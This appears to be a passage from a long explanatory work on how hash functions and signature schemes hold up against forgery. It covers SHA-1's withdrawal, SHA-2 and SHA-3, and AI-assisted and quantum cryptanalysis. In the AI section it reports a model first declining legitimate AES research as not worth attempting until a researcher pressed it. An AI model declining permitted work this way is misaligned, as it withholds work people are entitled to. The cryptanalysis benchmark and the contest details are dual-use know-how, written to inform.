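The forecast was good. The first collision came a year before Walker expected criminals to be able to produce one. By 2020 an ordinary collision cost about a quarter of what he had forecast for 2021, and a chosen-prefix collision, which is more dangerous, was estimated to cost close to his figure. When the 2015 estimate came out, Schneier told Threatpost, in *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, that he had not meant the forecast to be conservative: "I thought I was being accurate given the information I had at the time."

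The price of a SHA-1 collision fell about 250-fold between 2012 and 2020, from $2.77 million to $11,000. Leurent and Peyrin ran the old and new methods on the same graphics cards and found the new one roughly nine times faster. Without that improvement, a collision in 2020 would have cost about $97,000. Better mathematics therefore seems to have contributed a factor of 9 and cheaper computing a factor of 29. Walker had predicted a factor of 40 from cheaper computing by 2020 and none from mathematics.

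The factor of 29 probably overstates the contribution of cheaper hardware, because the starting price was wrong. One reader of Schneier's post pointed out that SHA-1 needed around 2^8 cycles per block, which made Walker's price about 60 times too high. Another objected that $350 a year rented a machine about ten times weaker than Walker's server, which made the price too low. Stevens's published figure was 2^61, twice what Walker assumed. With these corrections, a collision in 2012 would have cost between $500,000 and $900,000. Cheaper computing, including the move to GPUs, then accounts for a factor of between five and ten, about the same as better mathematics. Walker's forecast did well partly because his mistakes cancelled out.

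He also made his forecast late. By 2012 mathematicians had already removed about 20 of SHA-1's 80 bits of collision resistance, so he was forecasting the price of a known attack. The same model applied to the birthday search would have put the $43,000 collision 30 years later, in 2051. Another reader, meir, wrote at the time that a thousandfold improvement might turn up the next morning or in a couple of years, and that this was the hard part to predict.

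A forecast like Walker's can only use published attacks, so it gives an upper limit on what a collision costs the best-informed attacker. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that their method would have worked in 2010 on a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles, for a few million dollars. SHA-1 was still the most widely used hash function then. Flame's makers were using their own secret collision attack on MD5 at about that time, so a government could quite conceivably have had a similar lead on SHA-1, though no evidence of one has emerged.

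### Withdrawal

NIST responded to the 2005 attack within a year by encouraging a rapid move to SHA-2, the next family of hash functions. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for new digital signatures from the end of 2013. Companies moved more slowly. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, decided to phase out SHA-1 certificates. Most browsers planned to reject them from 1 January 2017. According to CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say*, that date reflected the falling cost of computing. The first public collision came less than two months after the deadline.

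The deadline for certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates was nearly extended. In 2015 the CA/Browser Forum considered a ballot to let them continue through 2016, but its sponsors withdrew it almost as soon as the new estimate of the cost of a collision appeared. SHA-1 was still handled better than MD5, which certificate authorities dropped only after somebody had forged a certificate.

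Outside browsers, SHA-1 lasted much longer. Up to 10% of credit card payment systems still relied on it in early 2017. Leurent and Peyrin found in early 2020 that about 17% of servers using SSH, a protocol for remote logins, signed connections with it. The old version of GnuPG used it by default for certifications, and the current version accepted those until Leurent and Peyrin reported their attack. Even low usage is a risk, because an attacker in the middle of a connection can often force both sides to use the weakest algorithm they support.

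Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to software, identifies every file and every saved version by its SHA-1 digest. Signing a version means signing its digest, so the signature depends on collision resistance. A reader commenting on Schneier's *New SHA-1 Attack* quoted Git's creator, Linus Torvalds, as calling the hash "purely a consistency check", which may be a fair description of its everyday job. By 2020 Git's developers had been working on a replacement for some time. Meanwhile they had added a collision detector by Stevens and Dan Shumow, similar to the one Stevens used on Flame's certificate. It detects the 2020 attack but isn't guaranteed to detect unpublished methods.

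In December 2022 NIST set 31 December 2030 as the end date for SHA-1. After that, it will move any approved cryptographic product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* reported that the federal government will not be allowed to buy these products. NIST (2023) also decided to remove SHA-1 from its hash standard, but had not begun drafting the revision when it updated its notice of the decision in February 2025.

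The 2030 date still stood in mid-2026, 21 years after the attack by Wang and colleagues and nine years after the first collision. In January 2026, users of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, were still discussing which uses of SHA-1 were allowed in its government-approved mode. Bonner (2026), in *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, recommended SHA-2 or SHA-3 for new designs, but said careful analysis might show that an existing protocol using SHA-1 is secure if it doesn't need collision resistance.

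In its 2015 rules, NIST told agencies to stop creating signatures and timestamps with SHA-1 but still let them verify old signatures. That is reasonable for a document that demonstrably existed before anyone could find collisions, since changing it now without invalidating the signature would take a second preimage. Many timestamping services apparently still supported SHA-1 in 2020, but a timestamp from then is less reassuring because the customer could have submitted one of two colliding files and kept the other.

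If computing costs keep halving every two years, older SHA-1 digests will not stay secure until 2326 either, even if nobody finds a faster attack. Finding a second preimage for a short file takes about 2^160 operations, which would become affordable around 2218. For a one-gigabyte file, the date would be about 2170.

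## SHA-2 and SHA-3, the hash functions that still hold

Nobody has published a collision for the full version of any SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash function. The main members of the SHA-2 family are SHA-256 and SHA-512. The US National Security Agency designed the family, and NIST published it in 2001, four years before the attack on SHA-1. SHA-3 came out of a public contest that NIST organised because of that attack. A trust hashing its deed today would almost certainly use one of these functions.

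### What SHA-256 changed

SHA-256 processes a message as a chain of 512-bit blocks, as MD5 and SHA-1 do. Its state has eight 32-bit words, while SHA-1's has five. It runs 64 steps per block, compared with 80 in SHA-1, but each step does more computation and changes two state words instead of one.

The bigger change is in how it stretches the block's sixteen words to cover all the steps. SHA-1 combines earlier words with XOR, a bitwise operation that has no carries. An attacker who flips certain bits in the first sixteen words therefore knows exactly which bits will flip in all the later ones. SHA-256 computes each later word as

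W(t) = σ1(W(t−2)) + W(t−7) + σ0(W(t−15)) + W(t−16)

where σ0 and σ1 each XOR together three rotated or shifted copies of a word, and the plus signs mean 32-bit addition. Addition produces carries, and these depend on the words themselves as well as on the differences between them. The attacker can no longer work out where a difference will go without also fixing many of the bits.

Local collisions, the building blocks of the SHA-1 attack, are also far harder to produce in SHA-256. Each one succeeds about one time in eight in SHA-1. An attacker on SHA-256 has to correct eight words instead of five, and Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Gregory Rose estimated in 2004 that this works about once in 2^39 attempts. Four such local collisions, if left to chance, would take more attempts than a birthday search.

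Some cryptographers still distrust SHA-256 because of its lineage. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2023) argues in *Reasons to prefer blake3 over sha256* that it descends from a weak function, and that NIST showed its own doubts by hastily organising the SHA-3 contest. Wilcox-O'Hearn helped design BLAKE3, a competing hash function, but NIST did want a successor that worked differently.

### The sponge

NIST received 64 submissions and accepted 51 for the first round. Fourteen reached the second round and five the final, according to Khovratovich (2026), in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026*, and published attacks eliminated dozens of candidates, some within months. The winner was Keccak, which NIST standardised as SHA-3 in 2015. Keccak uses a construction called a sponge. For SHA3-256 it works as follows:

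1. Start with a state of 1,600 zero bits. The first 1,088 bits are the rate and the other 512 are the capacity.
2. Pad the file and cut it into blocks of 1,088 bits.
3. XOR the first block into the rate, then scramble all 1,600 bits with a fixed routine of 24 rounds. Do the same for every other block.
4. Take the first 256 bits of the final state as the digest.

SHA-3 neither feeds the file directly into the capacity nor includes the capacity in the digest. In SHA-256, the digest is the entire final state, so anyone who knows a file's digest and length can continue hashing from there without seeing the file. This doesn't affect the founder's deed, but it matters to some protocols. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* mentions a related drawback, that SHA-256 alone doesn't behave enough like a random function for some hash-based signature schemes.

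The sponge also hinders the technique behind the MD5 and SHA-1 forgeries, which all relied on adding a common ending after the collision. Suppose a forger finds two files with the same SHA3-256 digest by blind guessing, which takes 2^128 operations. The other 1,344 bits of the two states will almost certainly differ, so the digests will stop matching as soon as he adds the same text to both files. To keep them matching, he needs two states that match in the 512-bit capacity. He can then choose the next pair of blocks to cancel any difference in the rate, but matching the capacity by guessing takes about 2^256 operations.

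Keccak's rounds use only XOR, AND, NOT and movements of bits, without the additions that SHA-256 uses. An attacker on SHA-256 can feed in a correcting word at every step, but a Keccak block enters only before the first round, so the attacker cannot intervene during the 24 rounds that follow. A method that breaks one design is therefore unlikely to break the other.

### How far the attacks reach

Cryptanalysts measure progress against an unbroken hash function by attacking versions with fewer steps. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright explain in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) that the best collision attacks on SHA-256 all target such versions, using differential cryptanalysis.

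Headlines tend to confuse two kinds of these results. In a full collision, the hashing of both files starts from the fixed constant in the standard. In a semi-free-start collision, the attacker also picks the starting state, which is the same for both files. This gives the attacker much more freedom, but the result is useless for forgery because real software always starts from the constant. It can still be a warning, as with MD5, where Dobbertin found a semi-free-start collision for all 64 steps in 1996 and a full collision followed eight years later.

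The record for full collisions on SHA-256 stood at 31 steps from 2013 until recently. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* attributes the delay to the need for new kinds of local collision, which researchers had been building by hand. In June 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues then reached 38 steps with a better search for differential paths, described in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*.

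| Function | Attack | Reach | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Full collision | 36 of 64 steps | 2^58.1 |
| SHA-256 | Full collision | 38 of 64 steps | 2^104.3 |
| SHA-256 | Semi-free-start collision | 39 of 64 steps | Carried out in 2024 |
| SHA-256 | Preimage | 45 of 64 steps | About 2^255.5 |
| SHA-512 | Full collision | 39 of 80 steps | 2^178 |
| Keccak with 160-bit capacity | Full collision | 6 of 24 rounds | Carried out in 2017 |
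| Keccak with 160-bit capacity | Preimage | 5 of 24 rounds | About 2^61, carried out in 2025 |

The 36-step attack is clearly feasible, since it needs about a fortieth as many operations as the SHA-1 chosen-prefix collision that Leurent and Peyrin computed on rented graphics cards. Extending it to 38 steps multiplies the work by 2^46. At 39 steps the method is no faster than a birthday search on SHA-256, because too much of the differential path has to be satisfied by chance.

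A later report, Antiporovich's *Organización de Zcash desafía a vulnerar criptografía con IA* (2026), covered the October launch of HashSmash, a contest to test cryptographic algorithms with AI, run by the cryptocurrency organisations Eigen Labs and Shielded Labs. The contest reportedly produced a faster attack on 39 steps of SHA-256. This would be a new record if it was a full collision, but if it was a semi-free-start collision, it would repeat with less computation what Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang had already done in 2024. A semi-free-start collision seems likelier, because "faster" suggests an earlier attack to beat, and in June there was no full-collision attack at 39 steps. But "faster" could also mean faster than a birthday search, so the report is weak evidence either way.

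The number of steps left in SHA-256 is not a safe guide to how long it will hold. Public research gained seven steps between 2013 and 2026, and 26 remain, but the next idea could add one step or twenty. Early in 2005, Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald had a theoretical attack on 53 of SHA-1's 80 steps, or 66%, and Wang and her colleagues reached all 80 that same year. The figure for SHA-256 is now 59%. The comparison is a little unfair to SHA-256, which has had 25 years of scrutiny and has much stronger local defences.

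The deed itself depends on resistance to second preimages, and SHA-256 looks far stronger against those than against collisions. The preimage attack in the table reaches more steps than any collision attack, but it takes only about 30% less work than blind guessing, a saving of half a bit.

Keccak has a wider margin. The two attacks in the table come from Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest*, which uses a capacity of 160 bits, so the target is about 2^80 operations, far below that of SHA3-256. According to Keccak Team's *News archives 2025* (2025), the five-round preimage took around seven days on 3,000 core groups of a new Sunway supercomputer. HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security* reports that the best collision attack on Keccak-256, the version that the cryptocurrency Ethereum uses, reaches 5 of 24 rounds.

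Keccak's designers think its 24 rounds are excessive and have proposed 12 for faster versions. They also say that Keccak has more published cryptanalysis than any other unbroken hash function, including SHA-256. The designers have an interest in promoting Keccak, but the Ethereum Foundation reached a similar view in November 2026, when it recommended Keccak-256 for signatures that must last for decades. Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that the foundation wanted "a security margin wide enough that breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis". It rejected the faster BLAKE3, partly because BLAKE3 has only seven rounds and there are few recorded attempts to attack it.

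### Whether AI will find the shortcut

All these records come from public research, most of it by a small number of specialists. If AI systems can do the same work, far more effort could go into attacks.

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who co-designed BLAKE3, argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that LLMs will not break any established symmetric design. Symmetric designs are hash functions and shared-key ciphers, most of which repeat a simple scrambling round many times. His main reason is that they lack mathematical structure. A public-key scheme rests on a problem in algebra or number theory, which gives an attacker something to reason about. BLAKE3 is a long series of XORs, additions and rotations, and he sees no simpler way to describe it. XOR and addition each destroy patterns that the other would preserve.

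Aumasson quotes a fellow cryptographer, Matthew Green, who compares designing symmetric ciphers to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green doubts that a large supply of extra intelligence will untangle the mess. Aumasson adds that the outer constructions, such as the sponge, are sound, and that nearly every attack on the inner rounds is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored thoroughly. He also points out that cryptanalysts often find a bias by experiment without knowing why it exists, which makes the task harder for a language model.

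*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic had published three days earlier, prompted his post. It describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked a seven-round version of AES-128, the most widely used cipher, which normally has ten rounds. AES is not a hash function, but SHA-256's compression function contains a block cipher, so research on ciphers and hash functions shares many techniques.

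Earlier attacks on seven rounds stored intermediate results in a huge table and looked up partial calculations in it. At one stage, the attacker had to guess a value with 256 possibilities and do a lookup for each. Mythos removed the guess by finding a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further optimisation the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

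That is a gain of eight to ten bits. Since the older attacks took about 2^99 operations, the new one still takes about 2^90. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, or roughly 6 × 10^32 bytes. Wang and her colleagues reduced the security of SHA-1 by eleven bits in 2005, but their attack applied to the full function. The AES result shows that a model can extend a long line of expert work, but it provides very little evidence about whether the last three rounds will be broken.

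How Mythos found the attack is more worrying. At first the model declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. Over three days, a researcher who was not an expert in cryptography sent it three short messages telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. Mythos then came up with the idea, and the whole project cost about $100,000. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. Aumasson thinks Mythos's failure to find an attack on full AES may matter more, but a government could afford far more than one project of this size.

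A result that Anthropic mentions only briefly is better evidence against Aumasson. LEA is a lightweight cipher with 24 rounds, built from additions, rotations and XORs, the same mixture he relies on for BLAKE3. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer, so LEA's messy design evidently did not prevent a very large improvement. But the attack does not reach the other 11 rounds, far fewer people have tried to break LEA than SHA-256, and Mythos's improvement on SHA-1 was less than a factor of ten.

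*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models more systematically, on 191 algorithms mostly from past NIST contests. The models had to submit working attack programs, which the test software ran against fresh secrets. They succeeded on 65% to 86% of the 49 algorithms with known practical breaks. The other 142 had no practical attack that the team could run within its limits, but the models broke 14 of them at full strength.

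Only two of those 14 breaks exploited a flaw in the design. One was in the encryption scheme SpoC, which skips an initial scrambling step when the message is empty. Two models independently used this to recover the whole key with two queries. The other was in KINDI, a public-key scheme whose published security proof contained a false lemma. Two more breaks exploited gaps in a specification, and the remaining ten exploited programming errors.

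Both design flaws were in the outer construction or its proof, and neither involved breaking well-mixed rounds, which fits Aumasson's view. But the flaws also somewhat weaken his first reason, that the outer constructions are secure, because this confidence rests on proofs. He reports that language models he asked to check proofs in Eurocrypt 2026 papers found problems in most of them, though a result can be true even if its proof is faulty. Many more people have read the sponge proof than KINDI's lemma.

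The benchmark provides almost no direct evidence about SHA-2 or SHA-3, because Fluri and colleagues left out the winner of the SHA-3 contest, and SHA-2 was never a candidate. Mythos 5 found collisions in heavily weakened versions of several obscure losing candidates, such as Arirang and NaSHA. Its searches on reduced versions of MD6 and the finalist Skein ran out of time. No model managed to implement the known attack on SIKE, although that attack takes only an hour on a laptop.

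These limits may be temporary. In May 2025, 14 months before the AES result, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* found that models struggled to decrypt anything beyond simple ciphers, and that some GPT models made mistakes even with Atbash, which just reverses the alphabet.

Aumasson's point about differential cryptanalysis may even weaken his argument. Wang broke SHA-1 with better differential paths, not a new class of attack, and better path searches also extended collisions on SHA-256 from 31 to 38 steps. Building a path means trying many options, running experiments and tracking hundreds of conditions, which AI agents can do in bulk. They will probably push the record past 38 steps. A practical collision on all 64 steps still looks unlikely within the next decade, and a second preimage much less likely. His argument is less reassuring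 over three centuries, because it concerns language models and the deed needs protection from every kind of attacker.

People may also have found weaknesses that they have not published. CryptoPotato's *Zcash Jumps 13% as Bitcoin Sinks to Two-Year Low* reported that on 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. This instruction suggests that the problem lies in public-key algorithms, since the post-quantum standards use SHA-2 and SHA-3 internally and moving to them would be a strange response to a broken hash function.

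### What a quantum computer could do

Quantum computers speed up blind guessing even when the hash function has no flaw. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about (π/4) × √N steps. The computer starts with all candidate inputs in an equal superposition, each with the same small amplitude. The square of an input's amplitude is the probability of measuring that input. Each step computes the hash for all candidates at once, flips the sign of the amplitude for any input with the right digest, and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This raises the amplitude of the right input by roughly 2/√N. After the last step, a measurement almost certainly returns that input.

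For the toy hash function with a 16-bit digest, Grover's algorithm finds a preimage in about 200 steps instead of 65,536. For SHA-256, it reduces the number of steps from 2^256 to about 2^128. These steps have to run one after another, so the threat is smaller than the common description, "halving the security level", suggests. At one microsecond per step, an optimistic speed for a quantum computer hashing a file, the search would take about 8 × 10^24 years. Splitting the search among many machines speeds it up only by the square root of the number of machines. To finish in 300 years, a forger would need about 8 × 10^44 quantum computers.

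Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp showed in 1997 how to find a collision in about 2^(n/3) steps, compared with 2^(n/2) for a birthday search. The attacker hashes 2^(n/3) inputs and stores the digests in a table, then uses Grover's algorithm to look for another input whose digest is in the table. For SHA-256, each stage takes about 2^85 steps, which would be a serious reduction from 2^128.

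Daniel J. Bernstein objected in 2009 that this ignores the hardware needed for the table, which has about 2^85 entries that the quantum computer must be able to access in superposition. Someone who could build that much hardware could instead build about 2^85 small conventional processors and run a birthday search on all of them in parallel. Each would need only about 2^43 steps, so they would finish far sooner than the quantum computer.

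His comparison assumes that a memory cell costs about as much as a tiny processor, which is debatable. In 2017 André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher found a quantum collision search that needs only about 2^51 entries of ordinary memory, but it takes around 2^102 sequential steps. At a microsecond per step, it would run for about 2 × 10^17 years. Quantum search therefore seems a minor threat to a 256-bit digest, and the conventional birthday search is still the attack to plan for.

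### The energy cost of guessing

Bitcoin miners compute SHA-256 continuously. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin put their cumulative total at about 2^96 hashes, according to U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Advocates for Stronger Crypto* (2025). Finding a SHA-256 collision by guessing would take about 2^128 hashes, roughly four billion times as many.

The earlier estimates for SHA-256 assumed an attacker who can afford 2^64 operations today. If the attacker could instead afford as many hashes as Bitcoin miners have ever computed, and costs kept halving every two years, collisions would become affordable around 2090 instead of 2154. Second preimages for a short file would become affordable around 2346, only twenty years after the court hearing.

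Costs can't halve forever, though. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Multiplying by the number of guesses gives a minimum for the whole search, even if each guess erased only a single bit:

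| Guesses | Minimum energy at room temperature | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2^80 | 3,500 joules | Less than one food calorie |
| 2^128 | 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours | About a year of Spain's electricity |
| 2^256 | 3 × 10^56 joules | The lifetime output of about three trillion Suns |

A real hash takes on the order of 100,000 bit operations. If each operation erases a bit, computing 2^128 hashes takes about 10^23 joules, more than a century of the world's current energy use. Today's hardware is far less efficient. A good Bitcoin mining machine uses about 1.5 × 10^-11 joules per hash, so 2^128 hashes would take 5 × 10^27 joules, equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 900 years.

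Finding a collision in a 256-bit digest by guessing would take an enormous amount of energy, but it is physically possible, and a civilisation with far more energy than ours might manage it. No machine bound by Landauer's limit could find a second preimage this way. Cooling the computer to 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy needed only about a hundredfold. With a 512-bit digest, a collision takes 2^256 guesses, as many as a second preimage for a 256-bit digest, so every kind of conventional guessing is beyond reach. The longer digest adds 32 bytes, and there is little reason to save them on a record that has to outlast its makers and whose makers might cheat.

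Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle run any calculation reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, and such machines would have to run slowly to save energy, but no known law sets a minimum energy per step. Quantum computers are reversible by nature, although correcting their errors requires constantly discarding information. The time Grover's search would take is a firmer obstacle than the energy it would use.

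Shortcuts are the more serious gap, because the calculation covers only the guesses an attacker has to make, and a shortcut reduces that number. The energy limit never protected SHA-1, because 2^80 guesses always took too little energy to reach it. A longer digest would not have saved MD5 either. An archive can hedge by storing both SHA-512 and SHA3-512 digests of the same file. Joux's method means the pair is not much stronger than the better of the two, but a forger has to match both, so a shortcut against one design would not be enough. The two functions need to differ internally. The Ethereum Foundation advised against pairing Keccak-256 with SHA3-256, because both use the same scrambling routine and a flaw in it would probably break both.

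## RSA and elliptic-curve signatures under quantum and AI attack

A trust that hashes its deed with SHA-512 still has to sign the digest, and in 2026 it would probably use RSA or an elliptic-curve signature. Both are far more vulnerable than the hash functions, and a break would do more damage because a forger who recovers the private key can sign whatever he likes. If he could only find hash collisions, he would still have to trick someone into signing one of his files.

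An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can quickly compute the private key. Elliptic-curve keys depend on a different problem, described below. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems.

### Factoring 21 with Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm never looks for the factors directly. It looks for a repeating pattern, and the factors follow from the length of the pattern. Suppose N is 21:

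1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 21, such as 2.
2. Divide the successive powers of 2 by 21 and keep the remainders. They run 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 6.
3. The sixth remainder is 1, so 2^6 − 1 = 63 is a multiple of 21.
4. Because 6 is even, 63 splits into (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), which is 7 × 9.
5. 21 divides the product but neither 7 nor 9 alone, so each of them shares a factor with 21. Euclid's method for common factors finds 7 in the first and 3 in the second.

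Some starting numbers fail, for example because the period is odd, but at least half work. An ordinary computer can do every step except the second, even for a 2,048-bit N, which has 617 digits. It can't feasibly find the period, which is usually hundreds of digits long too.

The quantum computer does only that step. For N = 21 it can work with the exponents from 0 to 511:

1. It puts all 512 exponents into an equal superposition and computes the remainder for every one of them at once.
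2. It measures the remainder. If the result is 4, the exponents still in superposition are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on, spaced 6 apart. Measuring them now would return one of them at random, which reveals nothing about the spacing.
3. It applies a quantum Fourier transform instead. The amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except near multiples of 512/6, which are about 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427.
4. It measures again and gets, say, 427. The fraction 427/512 is about 0.834, and the only fraction that close with a denominator below 21 is 5/6. The denominator is the period.

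A result of 171 would point to 1/3 instead. The attacker would see that 2^3 leaves a remainder of 8, not 1, and would run the machine again.

### Why elliptic curves break too

Points on an elliptic curve can be added using a geometric rule. The starting point P is public. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point K = kP, the sum of k copies of P. Computing K from k is fast, but there is no publicly known efficient method for computing k from K on an ordinary computer.

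The quantum attacker computes aP + bK for all pairs of numbers a and b in superposition. Since K = kP, the result is (a + kb)P. Raising b by 1 and lowering a by k leaves it unchanged, so the results repeat across the grid of pairs in a pattern that depends on k. A Fourier transform in both directions yields two numbers, c and d, where d is the remainder when kc is divided by the number of points. With 11 points and k = 4, the machine might return c = 3 and d = 1. The attacker can then recover k = 4, because it is the only value from 0 to 10 for which 3k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

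Elliptic-curve keys are popular because a 256-bit key is about as hard for an ordinary computer to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key. The shorter key is a weakness against a quantum computer, which has smaller numbers to handle. Hash functions lack the kind of mathematical pattern that quantum attacks exploit in RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker has to use Grover's search, which is much slower.

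### How the estimates fell

Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make far too many errors for a calculation of this length. Most estimates assume one error per thousand operations. Error correction combines several hundred physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Besides qubits, the main resource the calculation needs is Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1.

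In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in under a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. He used approximate arithmetic, stored idle qubits more densely, and reduced the resources needed to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum lowered the estimate to under 100,000 physical qubits, using error-correcting codes that encode more logical qubits in the same number of physical ones but need longer connections between the physical qubits.

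Estimates for elliptic curves have also fallen. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to cryptocurrencies, cites a 2017 estimate of about 2,330 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates to break secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reduced that to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Babbush and colleagues expect that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in minutes, nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates for similar hardware. Work by Cain and colleagues, cited in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a machine made of individually trapped atoms might need only 10,000 physical qubits, and that one with 26,000 would take days.

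| Year | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2022 | 256-bit curve | 317 million | 1 hour |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | – |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve, superconducting machine | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve, trapped atoms | About 26,000 | Days |

The rows assume different hardware and deadlines, so they are not strictly comparable, but the trend is clearly downward. The figure for RSA-2048 fell 200-fold in seven years, and none of that reduction came from better machines.

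Existing quantum computers are still far short of what an attack needs. *Quantum Horizon* puts the largest machines of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstration of logical qubits at 96, by a group from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in a single array, though they did not run calculations across it. The number of qubits in the atom-based design is now within a factor of ten of that array. But this comparison understates the gap, because an attack also needs those qubits to run almost without failure for days, which nobody has come close to doing.

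Forecast dates for the first successful attack are correspondingly imprecise. Long and colleagues cite a forecast of 2027 to 2033 for 256-bit curves, based on stated hardware assumptions. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum to US agencies, Vought (2026) wrote only that a machine capable of such an attack may arrive "in the coming decade".

Some dramatic estimates have been worthless. At the end of 2022 a Chinese group proposed that 372 physical qubits might be enough to break RSA-2048 with an algorithm other than Shor's. In the posts collected in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, Schneier (2026) first took this seriously and then added objections from other experts. The quantum researcher Scott Aaronson pointed out that the group had conceded, in one sentence near the end of its paper, that it did not know whether its method was any faster. There is no such doubt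 about Shor's algorithm, whose remaining obstacles are in engineering.

### AI agents and the point-addition circuit

Babbush and colleagues released a zero-knowledge proof and withheld their circuits. The proof let outsiders confirm that the circuits existed and needed the resources the team claimed. They argued that quantum attacks had become close enough to practical that publishing the details would be unwise.

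The secrecy didn't last, because André Schrottenloher soon published an open design with similar resource requirements. Gidney, one of the Google authors, wrote on his blog that the team's earlier papers had already revealed the key ideas. He added that announcing a secret solution is a great way to draw attention to a problem, and he expected this to multiply the number of people working on it, perhaps a hundredfold.

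One direct consequence was ECDSA.Fail, an open contest to design a more efficient circuit for adding two points on secp256k1. A full attack on the curve performs this addition a few dozen times. More than a hundred people took part, most of them with AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A program checked each submission, and the source of each improvement became public for others to build on. The score was the peak number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, so lower was better.

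The contestants put much of their work into division, which is needed to add two points on the curve. The circuit divides using a version of Euclid's method. An ordinary program can stop when it has the answer and discard its intermediate results. A quantum circuit has to run a fixed number of steps for every input and can't simply discard anything, so it keeps a record of the branches it takes in order to undo them later. The contestants compressed this record and made each step advance the calculation further.

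| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Google's unpublished circuit | – | – | 2.99 billion |
| Best entry by 26 July 2026 | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.50 billion |
| Version adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 1.96 billion |
| Best entry reported later | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.26 billion |

Long and colleagues report an 86% reduction, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion. This overstates the advance because the starting circuit was much worse than the state of the art. The benchmark was also easier than the real task because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas Shor's algorithm needs to select that point in superposition. The adapted version handles this selection, and its score in the table accounts for the 0.2% of random inputs on which it fails. That score is about a third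 lower than Google's, although the two teams counted resources differently.

A third is a modest reduction next to the 200-fold drop for RSA-2048, but the contestants achieved it within about four months of Google's paper, with commercially available agents and no special training. Long and colleagues say the agents complemented human judgement rather than replacing it. The task suited the agents unusually well because a computer could check every answer. A computer can also check most attacks on signatures. For example, someone who claims to have recovered a private key can prove it by signing a message.

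### The factoring records of September 2026

Ordinary computers are also getting better at breaking RSA. Like step 4 above, their best method, the general number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, such as 8² − 1² = 63 for N = 21. To find them, the sieve collects an enormous number of small relations and combines them by solving a huge system of equations. For RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number factored in February 2020, collecting the relations took 2,450 core-years and solving the equations took 250, according to Schneier's archive.

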